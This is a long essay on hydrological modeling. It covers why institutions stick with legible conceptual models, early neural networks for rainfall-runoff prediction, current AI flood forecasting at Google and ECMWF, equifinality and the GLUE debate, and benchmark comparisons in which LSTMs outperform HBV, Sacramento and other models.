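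They collected 1,529 papers from 1991 to 2018 whose abstracts mention one of seven models, among them HBV and Sacramento. They assigned each paper to its first author's institution and identified the model each institution used most. Among the 810 papers from institutions with at least five papers each, 74% used their institution's most common model, so knowing the first author's institution was usually enough to predict the model. At SMHI, the Swedish weather service that developed HBV, 94% of the papers used HBV.

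Addor and Melsen compare the 74% with 14%, or one in seven, which is what they would expect if institutions had no favorites. That baseline is too low, because they identified each favorite from the same papers they then counted. If an institution with five papers picked one of the seven models at random each time, its most-used model would still account for about 41% of its papers on average. The models also differ in popularity, and anyone who guessed the VIC model every time would be right for 33% of the abstracts. The 74% is still well above both figures.

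The effect of an institution's location is harder to rule out, because most of the studies concern catchments in the first author's own country. A Swedish institution mostly models snowy catchments, and HBV's developers built it for those, so using HBV in Sweden may be a sensible choice as well as a habit. To separate the two, Addor and Melsen searched the abstracts for words describing the purpose, landscape and scale of each study. They found some specialization, but not much. For example, hydrologists used Sacramento more for floods than for droughts, but they had applied five of the seven models in both tropical and alpine regions. Keywords are a crude measure, but they should have shown more of a pattern if people were choosing models to suit each study.

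All seven models are process-based, so the study shows only that habit affected the choice among legible models. A hydrologist who used HBV because colleagues used it was not choosing it over a neural network. But the result does undercut the argument that experts must have had good reasons for using legible models so widely.

Interviews gave results similar to the publication counts. Melsen (2022), in *It Takes a Village to Run a Model*, asked 14 modelers at three Western European institutions to explain the decisions behind one of their recent studies. Eight said they had chosen the model partly because colleagues had experience with it, and five mentioned a particular feature of the model. None tied the choice directly to the research question, and one said that the team had its tools and experience first, "and then we start asking questions". The sample was small and group leaders had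 suggested most of the participants, so it may not represent modelers more widely. The interviews also complicate the interpretation of the publication counts. Two modelers had applied to their institution because they liked its approach to modeling, but in a count of papers their choice of model would look like habit.

Staying with a familiar model also has advantages. Addor and Melsen point out that a hydrologist who has used one model for years can set it up quickly and find the origin of a suspicious result. Any trained person can read a diagram of buckets, but tracing a strange flood peak to one parameter takes practice with that particular model. So part of what people value in a legible model comes from long use, and they would lose it by switching even to another legible model. But setting up competing models takes so much work that hydrologists rarely compare them, so they seldom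 learn what another model would do better.

### Neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s

Hydrologists began experimenting with neural networks in the early 1990s. Hsu, Gupta and Sorooshian (1995), in *Artificial neural network modeling of the rainfall-runoff process*, trained one on the Leaf River in Mississippi, where it represented the link between rainfall and flow better than the Sacramento model did. They still preferred a legible model when the catchment's internal processes mattered. They called their method "by no means a substitute for conceptual watershed modeling" because its components had no physical meaning, and they recommended it for forecasting when nobody needed to model those processes.

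Other hydrologists doubted that neural networks were accurate. Gaume and Gosset (2003), in *Over-parameterisation, a major obstacle to the use of artificial neural networks*, argued that a network with many weights can fit the noise in its calibration data and then predict new data poorly. When they chose network size by performance on data held back from training, the best networks had only two or three hidden neurons and did about as well as a linear model. GR4J, a conceptual model with four parameters, appeared to do better than both.

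Another weakness was how these networks represented the state of the catchment. The usual network of the time had no memory like an LSTM's cell state, so modelers had to supply an input indicating how wet the catchment already was. They often used the most recent measured flow. In *Constraints of artificial neural networks for rainfall-runoff modelling*, de Vos and Rientjes (2005) found that this worked well for daily forecasts on the Geer, a Belgian river, but that hourly forecasts ran late because the network relied so heavily on the last measurement.

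The usual score, NSE, can barely reflect this fault. Suppose a river rises from 10 to 20 cubic meters per second, by 1 every hour, then falls back at the same rate. A forecast that repeats the last hourly reading is wrong by 1 every hour and gives no advance warning, yet its NSE is 0.88. When de Vos and Rientjes gave the network other indicators of wetness, including the soil-moisture component of GR4J, the timing improved but the overall fit got worse.

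According to one review of earlier work, most studies by 2005 had found that neural networks beat older statistical methods and performed about as well as conceptual models. For most of this period, therefore, hydrologists who stayed with conceptual models gave up little or no accuracy.

Practicing hydrologists were also slow to hear about neural networks. *Artificial Neural Networks in Hydrology. I* (2000), a review in an engineering journal, described them as "just becoming aware" of the method. Abrahart and See (2007), in *Let's accentuate the negative*, complained that researchers seldom tested or reported whether their models were robust enough for practical use. Abrahart, Anctil and colleagues (2012), in *Two decades of anarchy*, expected neural networks to have limited appeal for forecasting services until the forecasts came with confidence intervals. Neither objection has much to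 do with legibility, since a service can't run a model that fails when a rain gauge breaks, even if its staff understand the model.

Legibility did matter to some critics. Mount, Dawson and Abrahart (2013) report in *Legitimising data-driven models* that hydrologists often dismissed neural networks as advanced curve fitting. Mount and colleagues measured how strongly a network's forecast responded to each input across the range of flows. In their two examples, the complex networks with the best scores could behave less sensibly than simpler ones that scored only slightly worse. A modeler who looked only at the scores would not notice that giving up a little accuracy could yield a more sensible network.

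### What runs now

LSTMs trained on hundreds of catchments at once later outperformed conceptual models in benchmark tests. Google made the clearest break in operational forecasting, with river forecasts published on a public site called Flood Hub. Google Research's *Using AI to expand global access to reliable flood forecasts* (2024) reported that the company's neural networks made five-day forecasts about as reliable, on average, as existing global systems' estimates for the current day. Flood Hub then covered more than 80 countries. For its next model, Google increased the number of river gauges from 5,680 to nearly 16,000. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* puts the coverage at 100 countries with verified data, and up to 150 including places with no real gauge.

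*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the version now in use. In basins with gauges, it forecasts six days ahead as reliably as the first version estimated the current day's flow. In basins without gauges, it does so one day ahead. The new version also addresses several of the old practical objections. It predicts a probability distribution instead of a single flow, as the first version also did, and it keeps working when a source of weather data drops out.

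The upgrade also fixed a fault in the first version, which used one LSTM for past weather and a second for forecast weather. At the handover between them, the second network sometimes started with a cell state outside its normal range. The predicted flow then jumped, and for the first few days of the forecast it reflected the network's return to its normal range instead of the rain. Google's engineers replaced the two separate networks with two stacked ones that both run through the whole period. They could find the cause because they had designed the handover themselves, much like the developers who repaired the weather network that failed at the poles.

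The river model behind Google's Flood Hub has no physical equations, but much of its input still depends on physical models. Its sources include the physics-based weather forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and GraphCast, a neural network trained on a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with a physical model. If weather centers shut down their physical models, Flood Hub would lose part of its input.

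National and international services have mostly added neural networks alongside their existing models. ECMWF has provided the computing for the European and global flood awareness systems for over 15 years, using process-based river models. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) presents an LSTM as a possible complement to those models. ECMWF researchers trained it on 40 years of reconstructed weather in more than 18,000 basins, then adjusted it using four years of real weather forecasts, whose errors follow different patterns. It matched or beat Google's model at 43% of the stations the two models shared. In tests it raised no false alarms, even for floods expected once in 50 years, but any model can achieve this by seldom raising alarms. It also missed some floods, especially the rarest, which is a serious weakness for a warning service.

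The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested Google's model against conceptual models that it had calibrated for its own rivers. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports that the forecasts were of comparable quality. This is Google's account of its partner's test, though the claim is modest for a product announcement. The result suggests that a service with good local models has much less to gain from switching than a country with none.

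The US National Water Model is process-based. *From Mapping to Prediction* (Graham and Speranza, 2026), an article from the mapping company Esri, describes how the National Water Center turned a detailed model of the country's watersheds into flood forecasts for individual neighborhoods. The government designed a successor framework, NextGen, to run different models in different catchments, including an LSTM, a type of neural network. Hydrologists could therefore switch to the LSTM one catchment at a time, wherever it did better.

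Weather forecasting has adopted AI models faster. ECMWF has run a neural network called AIFS as a regular service since February 2025, and the US weather service introduced its own AI models that December. Both kept their physics-based models running. Climate assessments still depend on process-based models. The IPCC used models like CESM2 for its 2021 projections, together with observations and simpler models fitted to reproduce the large models' results.

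### Does frequent checking explain the pattern?

One explanation is that services will accept an opaque model if they can check its forecasts against observations every day, and will keep a physical model if they can't check its projections for decades. A river forecaster knows by next week whether this week's forecast was right, but nobody can check a projection for 2080 until that year, and until then the physics is a large part of the reason to believe it. Mount and colleagues similarly said that hydrologists mostly confined the older networks to forecasting in a single catchment, where a good fit to observed flow was a sufficient test and nobody had to justify the mechanism.

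| Use | When observations check it | What services run |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Within days | Neural networks beside physical models |
| River forecasts, gauged rivers | Within days | Mostly process-based models; neural networks at Google |
| River forecasts, ungauged rivers | Seldom, if ever | Process-based models; neural networks at Google |
| Floods for spillway design | Perhaps never | HBV in Sweden |
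| Climate projections | After decades | Process-based models |

The explanation fits the top and bottom of the table well, but not the middle. River forecasts were checked against observations just as often in 1995 as they are now, yet services made little use of neural networks then. Frequent checking may make an opaque model acceptable, but nobody has a reason to switch to one until it is also clearly better.

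Some of Google's most valuable forecasts are for ungauged rivers, where nobody measures the flow and so nobody can check the forecasts against it the next day. Google instead tests the model on gauges it left out of training. This shows how the model performs on rivers that are new to it, provided the ungauged rivers resemble the gauged ones. Users therefore seem to accept an opaque model if somebody can test it in advance on cases similar to the ones that matter, and a daily check is only one way to do that. River modelers can set aside some of their thousands of rivers for testing, but climate modelers have only one planet and no data from its future warmer climate to test against.

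Daily checks also give a service limited evidence about floods, because on most days there is no flood. ECMWF tested its LSTM on four years of data, and the chance of a 50-year flood at any one gauge in four years is about 8%. About 160 such floods would be expected across its 2,000 basins, but they would come from far fewer storms, since one storm can flood many rivers. A service that watched only its own river would wait 50 years on average to check its model against a flood that large, which is the check it cares about most. It has to rely on results from other rivers, as Swedish engineers did when they came to trust HBV for spillway floods.

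### Cost, accountability and inertia

Cost is another explanation that fits parts of the table, since neural networks are cheap to run. Higgs (2026), on a University of Reading blog, writes that AI weather forecasts are faster to compute than physics-based ones at comparable accuracy, and Nearing and Cohen describe Google's river model as relatively inexpensive to train. Cost probably explains some of the appeal for countries that have never been able to afford a forecasting system. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because physical climate models are among the most expensive of all, which would give climate modelers a strong reason to switch too.

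Accountability could explain why services keep a physical model running beside the new one. Google's *Flood Hub* describes its flood conditions as approximate and refers users to official sources, but official services have nobody else to refer people to. *Challenges of operational river forecasting* also notes that forecasts often include anecdotal information and factors that the model leaves out. A forecaster who knows that an upstream dam is releasing water may find it easier to correct a model whose parts represent physical processes. Still, official weather services do use neural networks, so accountability at most slows adoption and discourages outright replacement.

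Inertia is the rival explanation with the most direct evidence, which comes from Addor and Melsen. Google arguably fits their pattern, in which the institution predicts the model, as well as anyone. It uses LSTMs, and the researchers behind its current model include Kratzert and Klotz, who tested the LSTM on American catchments in 2018. Inertia explains less about ECMWF, which adopted a neural network for weather while still exploring one for rivers. The checking explanation doesn't account for that difference either, since both kinds of forecast can be tested against observations within days.

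The climate row, which seems to support the checking explanation best, is weaker evidence than it looks. Higgs attributes confidence in physics-based weather models partly to decades of development and validation, which taught people where the models fail. Climate models have a similar history, so trust in them may come from their long record as much as from their readable parts. Also, for most of the history of climate projection, no neural network could simulate decades of climate. Climate modelers who used physical models in those years weren't giving up accuracy for legibility, because no opaque model was more accurate.

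## Equifinality: why a legible model can fit well and still be wrong

People usually trust a legible model because its parts make physical sense and its output fits the observations. Since the early 1990s, the British hydrologist Keith Beven has argued that a model can pass both tests and still be wrong about the river, because many different descriptions of a catchment fit its records about equally well. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) traces the word "equifinality" to geomorphology, the study of landforms, where quite different histories can produce similar valleys. Someone who sees only the valley may be unable to tell which history produced it, much as a hydrologist with only a flow record may not know which description of the catchment is right.

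### Two explanations of one river

Take a model with two parameters:

runoff = a × b × measured rain

Here a is the runoff fraction, the share of rain that reaches the river, and b corrects the rain gauge's reading. If the gauge stands on a hill that gets more rain than the rest of the catchment, b is below 1. Both parameters have a plain physical meaning.

Suppose the gauge collects 100 mm of rain and the river carries away 40 mm. One hydrologist sets a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, so the gauge reads too high and half of the real rain runs off. Another sets a = 0.4 and b = 1.0, so the gauge is right and 40% of the rain runs off. Both models give 40 mm, and they agree on every other storm too. Their NSE would therefore be identical, and a longer record would not help to choose between them.

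Then landowners clear the forest, which raises a by 0.2. The first model now predicts 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 mm and the second predicts 0.6 × 1.0 × 100 = 60 mm. Any pair whose product is 0.4 fits the old record perfectly and predicts 40 + 20b mm after the clearing. The forecast depends on b, which we can't determine from the flow record.

Calibrating a real model leaves much more room for this. Beven (2026), in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, recalls work by Thyer and colleagues in which the calibration could multiply each storm's rainfall by its own factor, in effect a separate b for every storm. The factors ranged from 0.5 to more than 3. Beven considers them physically unrealistic and thinks they compensated for faults in the model and the data together.

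The manifesto explains how such a thing can happen. Models often predict too little flow when a catchment is wetting up after a long dry spell. A calibration that can alter the rainfall will add rain to the first storms, which improves the fit but may leave too much water in the soil store. It can then correct that by removing rain from later storms. The simulated flow ends up close to the observed flow, although the rain gauges may have been right all along. (Errors in climate models can cancel in a similar way, as they did in CESM2.)

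Adding more physics doesn't solve equifinality and often makes it worse. Each new process needs parameters, and hydrologists usually have to calibrate those against the same flow record. *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (2012) notes that leaving out a process could spoil predictions of the future, but that testing an included process requires input data and parameter values that are hard to obtain for a real catchment. According to the manifesto, even a hydrologist with perfect equations would face equifinality, because the rainfall and flow data would still contain errors.

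The manifesto reports that measurements from inside the catchment, such as groundwater levels, had done disappointingly little to narrow the choice of rainfall-runoff models. A well, like a soil-moisture probe, measures only one point. The modeler then has to either give that point its own parameter values, and use much of the new information to estimate them, or accept a margin of error too wide to rule out most of the competing models.

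### Keeping every model that fits

If many parameter sets fit, a hydrologist can keep all of them and see how far their predictions differ. Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, introduced a procedure for this called GLUE, short for generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation. In its usual form it has five steps:

1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter, and draw thousands of parameter sets at random from those ranges.
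2. Run the model with each set and score the result against observations, for example by NSE.
3. Reject every set that scores below a chosen threshold.
4. Give each remaining set a weight that increases with its score, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Make a prediction with each remaining set, sort the predictions from lowest to highest, and add up the weights along the way. The values at which the total passes 5% and 95% are the prediction bounds.

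The two-parameter model shows what this does. Suppose the observed flow of 40 mm could be wrong by up to 5 mm. The hydrologist rejects any set that gives less than 35 or more than 45 mm, and lets the weight fall in a straight line from 1 at 40 mm to 0 at either limit. Here are seven draws, with weights not yet scaled:

| a | b | Flow now (mm) | Weight | Flow after clearing (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
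| 0.50 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 40.5 | 0.9 | 58.5 |
| 0.35 | 1.1 | 38.5 | 0.7 | 60.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.7 | 42.0 | 0.6 | 56.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 60.0 | rejected | |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 24.0 | rejected | |

The five surviving sets predict between 56 and 60.5 mm after the clearing, with a weighted average of 58.2 mm. If the hydrologist drew thousands of sets, with *a* between 0.3 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.7 and 1.1, the survivors' predictions would span almost the whole range from 49 to 67 mm, although those near the ends would carry little weight. Sets that agree to within 10 mm under present conditions can therefore differ by as much as 18 mm in their predictions for after the clearing.

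GLUE treats each parameter set as a unit because a model built from typical values of each parameter, taken separately, may not fit. The pairs (1.0, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.0) both give 40 mm of flow, but their average, (0.7, 0.7), gives 49 mm.

Searches of this type are older than GLUE. The manifesto describes one from 1968, in which the geophysicist Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior. He compared them with the Earth's mass and moment of inertia, the travel times of seismic waves, and 97 periods at which the whole planet vibrates. The standard model of the time failed, but six of the random models passed every test. Three of the six had an implausible density profile deep in the mantle. The other three described quite different interiors, and a search for the single best fit would have found only one of them.

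The weak point of the procedure is the threshold for accepting a model. One early study simply kept the best 30% of its models. In another, on algae in a Dutch lake, the modelers had to widen their limits by 50% before even the simplest model produced an acceptable run. In his manifesto, Beven therefore asks modelers to set limits for each observation in advance, based on how wrong the measurement could be, and to reject any model that strays outside them. Sometimes this rules out every model, as when every version of one detailed hydrological model failed 10 of its 13 tests. Beven considers such a result useful because it shows that something is wrong with the model or the data, which a modeler who always keeps the best available fit may never find out.

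### Whether the weights mean anything

Critics of GLUE say that its weights are not probabilities, although they look like them. Mantovan and Todini made the best-known version of this objection in *Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment* (2006), where they called the method incoherent. Martina and Mantovan (2007) framed the problem as GLUE's failure to extract information efficiently from the observations.

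In standard statistics, a likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given model is right. If a model's daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, its likelihood is proportional to

$$(\sigma^2)^{-T/2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors and $T$ is the number of days. Suppose one model's error variance is 5% larger than another's. After 100 days the likelihoods favor the better model by $1.05^{50}$, or about 11 to 1. After 1,000 days they favor it by $1.05^{500}$, or about 40 billion to 1. Now let GLUE weight the same two models by NSE, and suppose their scores are 0.80 and 0.79. The odds are 1.01 to 1 after 100 days and still 1.01 to 1 after 1,000. Ten times as much evidence has changed nothing, which is a strange way to learn from data.

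In *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) reply that odds of 40 billion to 1 are much stranger, because they depend on treating each day's error as independent evidence. If a gauge misses a storm, the model's soil store will be too dry for weeks, and all those days will be wrong for the same reason. If errors last about 20 days, 1,000 days contain only about 50 independent pieces of evidence, and the odds fall to about 3 to 1. They add that a modeler willing to make strong assumptions about the errors can use a formal likelihood inside GLUE, which makes the standard method a special case of GLUE. When they slightly changed Mantovan and Todini's own hypothetical example so that the assumptions about errors no longer held, the standard method produced well-defined but incorrect parameter values.

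Beven, Smith and Wood (2011), in *On the colour and spin of epistemic error*, argue that a better statistical error model can allow for persistent errors only if those errors keep the same pattern. Many errors in hydrology are what they call epistemic, meaning that they come from a lack of knowledge about particular events, such as where snow drifted in one winter, or how much water passed when a flood rose above the highest level at which anyone had measured the flow. The next storm brings different errors, so a pattern fitted to past ones may not hold.

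Each side's criticism of the other is correct. A formal likelihood with the wrong error model can make a hydrologist far too confident. But GLUE's bounds don't mean what most users would expect of a 90% range. The manifesto concedes that they aren't guaranteed to contain any particular share of future observations, and Beven and colleagues accept that the choice of threshold is subjective. The manifesto also accepts standard methods for real-time forecasting, where new observations keep correcting the model and it doesn't need to represent the catchment realistically.

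This dispute doesn't affect the example of the two hydrologists and their forest. All pairs with a × b = 0.4 produce the same errors every day, so they have the same likelihood under any formula. Even a flawless statistical analysis could estimate only the product from the flow record, so any conclusion about b alone would come from assumptions made beforehand.

### Right answers for the right reasons

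In *Getting the Right Answers for the Right Reasons* (2006), the geoscientist James Kirchner argued that a model with many adjustable parameters can become a "mathematical marionette" that matches the calibration data even if its assumptions are unrealistic. He recommended building models with as few parameters as possible, so that they have some chance of failing, and then testing them in ways that could expose a false assumption.

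River flow alone is a poor test of whether a model represents a catchment correctly. Chemical tracers show that in many catchments much of the water in a flood was already underground before the storm began. A model that sends the new rain straight to the river may reproduce the flood's size and timing while being wrong about where the water came from. That error wouldn't matter for a flood warning, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know when a pesticide spread last week will reach the river.

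Twenty years earlier, Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, had proposed testing a model according to its intended use. To use a model in a drier climate, hydrologists should calibrate it on wet years and test it on dry ones. To use it on a river without a gauge, they should test it on a gauged river left out of the calibration. The hardest test changes both the place and the conditions. Klemeš called the power of these tests rather modest, and considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

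Hydrologists mostly ignored the harder tests. Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009), in *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models*, found that more than two decades later only the ordinary split-sample test was in standard use. They suspect that the likely results put model developers off. As an example they give scores for the four-parameter model GR4J, to which Le Moine applied the full scheme in 600 French catchments:

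| Test | What differs from calibration | Median score | A quarter of catchments scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | The years | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Differential split-sample | The years and the conditions | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Proxy-basin | The catchment | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Proxy-basin differential | The catchment and the conditions | 0.54 | 0.16 |

(The scores are NSE calculated on the square roots of the flows, which gives floods less weight than usual.)

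Almost all of the drop from the first test to the others, which Andréassian and colleagues describe as drastic, comes from moving to another catchment. The change in conditions lowered the median by only 0.01. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to use GR4J under a different climate, provided that the future differs from the past no more than the contrasting periods in French records differ from one another.

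A model can also pass a demanding test that is unrelated to its intended use. The two models of the forested catchment would do equally well in wet and dry years, because they predict the same flow from any amount of rain. Only a test in which a changes and b stays the same can tell them apart. Klemeš's scheme allows for such a test, since it includes transfer between types of land use, but the test requires a catchment where the land use changed while the gauges were running.

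### The promise of 1982

In the early 1980s many hydrologists expected physics to make such tests less necessary. Beven and O'Connell made the case in a 1982 report on distributed models, which are detailed and grid-based. They expected these models to represent a catchment's processes better than simple stores could. They also expected modelers to be able to adjust the parameters when a catchment changed, because each parameter described something physical. If someone cut down a forest, for example, the modeler would put in the values for grass.

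Beven now writes that neither idea proved correct. The equations weren't realistic enough, and nobody could estimate the parameter values with any certainty. *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling* (Beven, 1993) had already called using these models "more an exercise in prophecy than prediction". The manifesto lists estimating new parameter values for a changed catchment as an unsolved problem, and likely the hardest.

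The forest example made this look easy by assuming that the clearing raises a by exactly 0.2. If the true increase could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the first hydrologist's forecast runs from 48 to 64 mm and the second's from 50 to 70 mm. Each range is much wider than their original disagreement of 4 mm. A modeler who knows that a stands for the runoff fraction knows which number to change, and in which direction, but not by how much.

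Beven's admission carries some weight because he helped make the promise. But it is a brief verdict in a commentary, without a count of successes and failures. A method can also disappoint its inventors and still do better than the alternatives. When Behfar, Booij and Nourani tested two conceptual models and two neural networks under conditions that differed from those of calibration, the conceptual models performed better. The failure of the 1982 promise therefore removes one argument for preferring physically based models, but experiments are still needed to determine which models cope better with changing conditions.

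### Neural networks have the same problem

Some hydrologists have suggested to Beven that a well-trained neural network solves the equifinality problem, but he can't see how. A network learns from the same flawed rainfall and flow data as a conceptual model, and has far more weights to set than the conceptual model has parameters. There is no obvious reason why another set of weights or another network design shouldn't fit almost as well. Part of the network's advantage over conceptual models might even come from learning consistent errors in the data, such as a gauge that always reads low. Learning such an error would improve forecasts for as long as the gauge stayed in place.

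Some equifinality in neural networks is certain but harmless. Swapping two cells of an LSTM, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Equifinality would be harmful if two networks gave the same predictions for the past but different ones for a changed catchment. Beven knows of no study that has looked for equifinality in the weights or structures of river-flow networks, so the argument rests on expectation rather than on a result.

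Hydrologists now train LSTMs on hundreds of catchments together, some with forest and some without. This should reduce the problem, because the same weights have to fit every catchment, which rules out many explanations that would survive on a single river. But cleared catchments tend to differ from forested ones in soil, slope and climate, and a network could attribute the effect of the trees to any of these. It would then fit all the catchments well but wrongly predict what happens when someone cuts down a forest and the soil stays the same.

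Machine-learning researchers have tested for the same fault, which they call underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting weights. The resulting networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on data unlike the training set, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera not used for the training images. Test scores would therefore have given a developer almost no basis for choosing among networks that behaved differently in use.

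D'Amour and colleagues also give an example with a perfectly legible model, the standard one for epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of people each case infects per day and $D$ is how many days a case stays infectious. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. That fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$, and it fits $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. In the first case each patient infects three others, and an unchecked epidemic eventually reaches about 94% of the population. In the second each patient infects 1.4 others, and it reaches about 51%. The early case counts are almost identical. This is the forest example again, with a difference where a minus sign replaces the product, and it shows that underspecification doesn't depend on a model being opaque.

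*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) later offered a way to measure the problem. It describes how to train several models that score about equally well on familiar data but are forced to differ from one another. The more such models a researcher can find, the less the data narrow the choice of model. The paper concludes that scores on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data. It adds that even a high score on unfamiliar data may be an accident, which is close to Klemeš's view that passing a test is necessary but not sufficient. The networks in these experiments are old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their size, because data on which two models give the same answers can't show which will do better elsewhere.

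### Separating the rivals

Legible models and neural networks can therefore both fit well for the wrong reasons, but they differ in what a person can do about it. Anyone who reads the equation for the forested catchment can see that an error in a can offset an error in b, and can work out that several more rain gauges, spread over the catchment, would separate a from b. If those gauges average 80 mm when the old gauge reads 100 mm, then b is 0.8 and the forecast after clearing is 56 mm.

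A network trained on the same storms would learn to turn 100 mm of measured rain into 40 mm of flow. It would have no separate number for the gauge, so inspecting it would not reveal that the predicted effect of clearing the forest depends on whether the gauge is accurate. Several such networks might disagree about cleared land, but to settle the disagreement, a hydrologist would still have to trace it to something an instrument can measure.

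This advantage applies only to explanations already in the model. Suppose that half of the rain runs off and the rain gauge is accurate, but 10 mm of the runoff flows underground and never passes the flow gauge. The river again carries 40 mm. Better rain gauges would show that b is 1.0, and the hydrologists would settle on a = 0.4 more confidently than before, although the true value is 0.5. Readable equations can't prove that the process they describe is the real one, but they state each explanation clearly enough for someone to test it. A hydrologist who suspects a leak can add it to the model as a third term and look for the missing water.

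## Benchmark comparisons: how much accuracy legible models gave up

Using readable equations reduces accuracy only if some unreadable model predicts better, and for most of the 1990s and 2000s none clearly did. Around 2019, researchers began training LSTMs on hundreds of catchments at once, and these models clearly predicted better. Testing on so many rivers also let the researchers measure the difference properly.

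### Hundreds of catchments, one test

A good score on one river is weak evidence, because NSE depends so much on the river. In a large-sample test, researchers give every model weather records for hundreds of catchments and score its predictions on years not used for calibration. They usually report the median score, which a few very poor results barely affect. The standard American dataset, CAMELS, covers 671 catchments where people have altered the river relatively little. It includes daily weather and flow records for each catchment and describes its terrain, soil, vegetation and climate.

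Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained a single LSTM on 531 of these catchments. They trained it on data from late 1999 to 2008 and tested it on the ten years before that. To predict one day's flow, the network received 270 days of weather and 27 fixed numbers describing the catchment, such as its mean elevation and aridity. Because training starts from random weights, they trained eight copies and also scored them as an ensemble, by averaging their predictions.

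For the competing models they took existing runs from other research groups, so they had no chance to calibrate a rival carelessly. All the models used the same weather data and the same years. These are the scores for the 447 catchments that every group had modeled (mHM and FUSE are process-based, like HBV, Sacramento and VIC):

| Model | Fitted to | Median NSE | Catchments scoring 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
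| LSTM, average of 8 | All catchments together | 0.758 | 1 |
| LSTM, single | All catchments together | 0.731 | 1 |
| HBV, average of 100 | Each catchment | 0.676 | 9 |
| mHM | Each catchment | 0.666 | 7 |
| FUSE, best of 3 versions | Each catchment | 0.650 | 10 |
| Sacramento | Each catchment | 0.603 | 13 |
| VIC | Each catchment | 0.551 | 10 |
| mHM | All catchments together | 0.527 | 29 |
| VIC | All catchments together | 0.307 | 41 |

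The fairest comparison is between the two averages, which have median NSE scores of 0.758 for the LSTM and 0.676 for HBV. NSE is 1 minus a ratio of squared errors, so HBV leaves 0.324 of the variation in flow unexplained and the LSTM leaves 0.242. The LSTM's squared error is therefore 25% lower, and its typical error about 14% smaller. A hydrologist who used the best legible model in 2019 gave up roughly that much accuracy.

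The LSTM's advantage was mainly in overall fit. On separate measures of peak flows and low flows, Kratzert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between a slightly modified LSTM and the two best process-based models. HBV matched average flow slightly better.

Pooling the catchments made the legible models less accurate and the LSTM more accurate. When a single set of rules converted catchment descriptions into parameters for every catchment, mHM's score fell from 0.666 to 0.527 and VIC's from 0.551 to 0.307. The LSTM did best when trained on all the catchments, provided it also received their descriptions, which were 27 numbers for each catchment. Without them, its average-of-eight score across the 531 catchments dropped from 0.76 to 0.64.

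The modified network, called the entity-aware LSTM (EA-LSTM), also provides a direct measure of how much accuracy was lost for a small gain in legibility. The catchment description alone controls its input gate, and so determines how strongly each of the 256 cells takes in new information in that catchment. Researchers can then see which catchments the network treats as similar, and these groups matched geographical regions even though the network never received a location. The change lowered the median NSE by 0.016, which Kratzert and colleagues considered an acceptable loss.

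Later American tests found larger gaps. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) gives the best reported LSTM result on CAMELS as 0.821, against 0.705 for Sacramento. That LSTM result averaged ten networks, each given three different weather datasets at once. A neural network can easily take all three, but a bucket model normally has one input for rain. In *Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020), LSTMs beat the US National Water Model by 0.11 to 0.16 on daily flow and by about 0.19 on hourly flow. In hourly forecasts, the best network had a median peak-timing error of about three and a half hours, against more than six for the National Water Model. The National Water Model often did better on total volume, especially at low flow.

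### Britain and the Great Lakes

*Benchmarking data-driven rainfall–runoff models in Great Britain* (Lees, Buechel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on 518 British rivers. The median NSE was 0.88 for the LSTM and 0.86 for the EA-LSTM. The four conceptual models scored 0.80 (Sacramento), 0.78 (a version of VIC), 0.77 (PRMS) and 0.76 (TOPMODEL).

The gap to Sacramento was again 0.08, but this test was less even. The conceptual models had an advantage because their calibration years included the test years. But they had no snow component, and the LSTM gained most in the snowy northeast of Scotland and the chalk country of southeast England. Their calibration was also crude, since another group had drawn 10,000 random parameter sets and kept the best. Sacramento has 12 parameters, and trying just two values of each in every combination would already take 4,096 runs. Some of the British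 gap therefore reflects the conceptual models' setup, and a better-prepared legible model would have narrowed it.

The Great Lakes comparison addressed this objection by letting teams choose and set up their own models. *The Great Lakes Runoff Intercomparison Project Phase 4* (Mai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 models on 212 river gauges in the United States and Canada. Every team used the same weather, soil, land-cover and elevation data. The organizers released the weather data for 2000 to 2010 first and withheld the data for 2011 to 2017 until all the teams had finished calibrating. They also reserved 71 of the gauges for testing, so the hardest test used gauges and years that were not part of the calibration.

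The study's only machine-learning model predicted river flow best in every test, including the hardest. The models that teams had calibrated river by river did well on new years of data but were less accurate on new rivers. The study also scored evaporation, soil moisture and snow, but that comparison excluded the machine-learning model because it produced only river flow. It therefore can't replace a process-based model for a water manager who needs all four quantities.

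### What the gap says about hydrology

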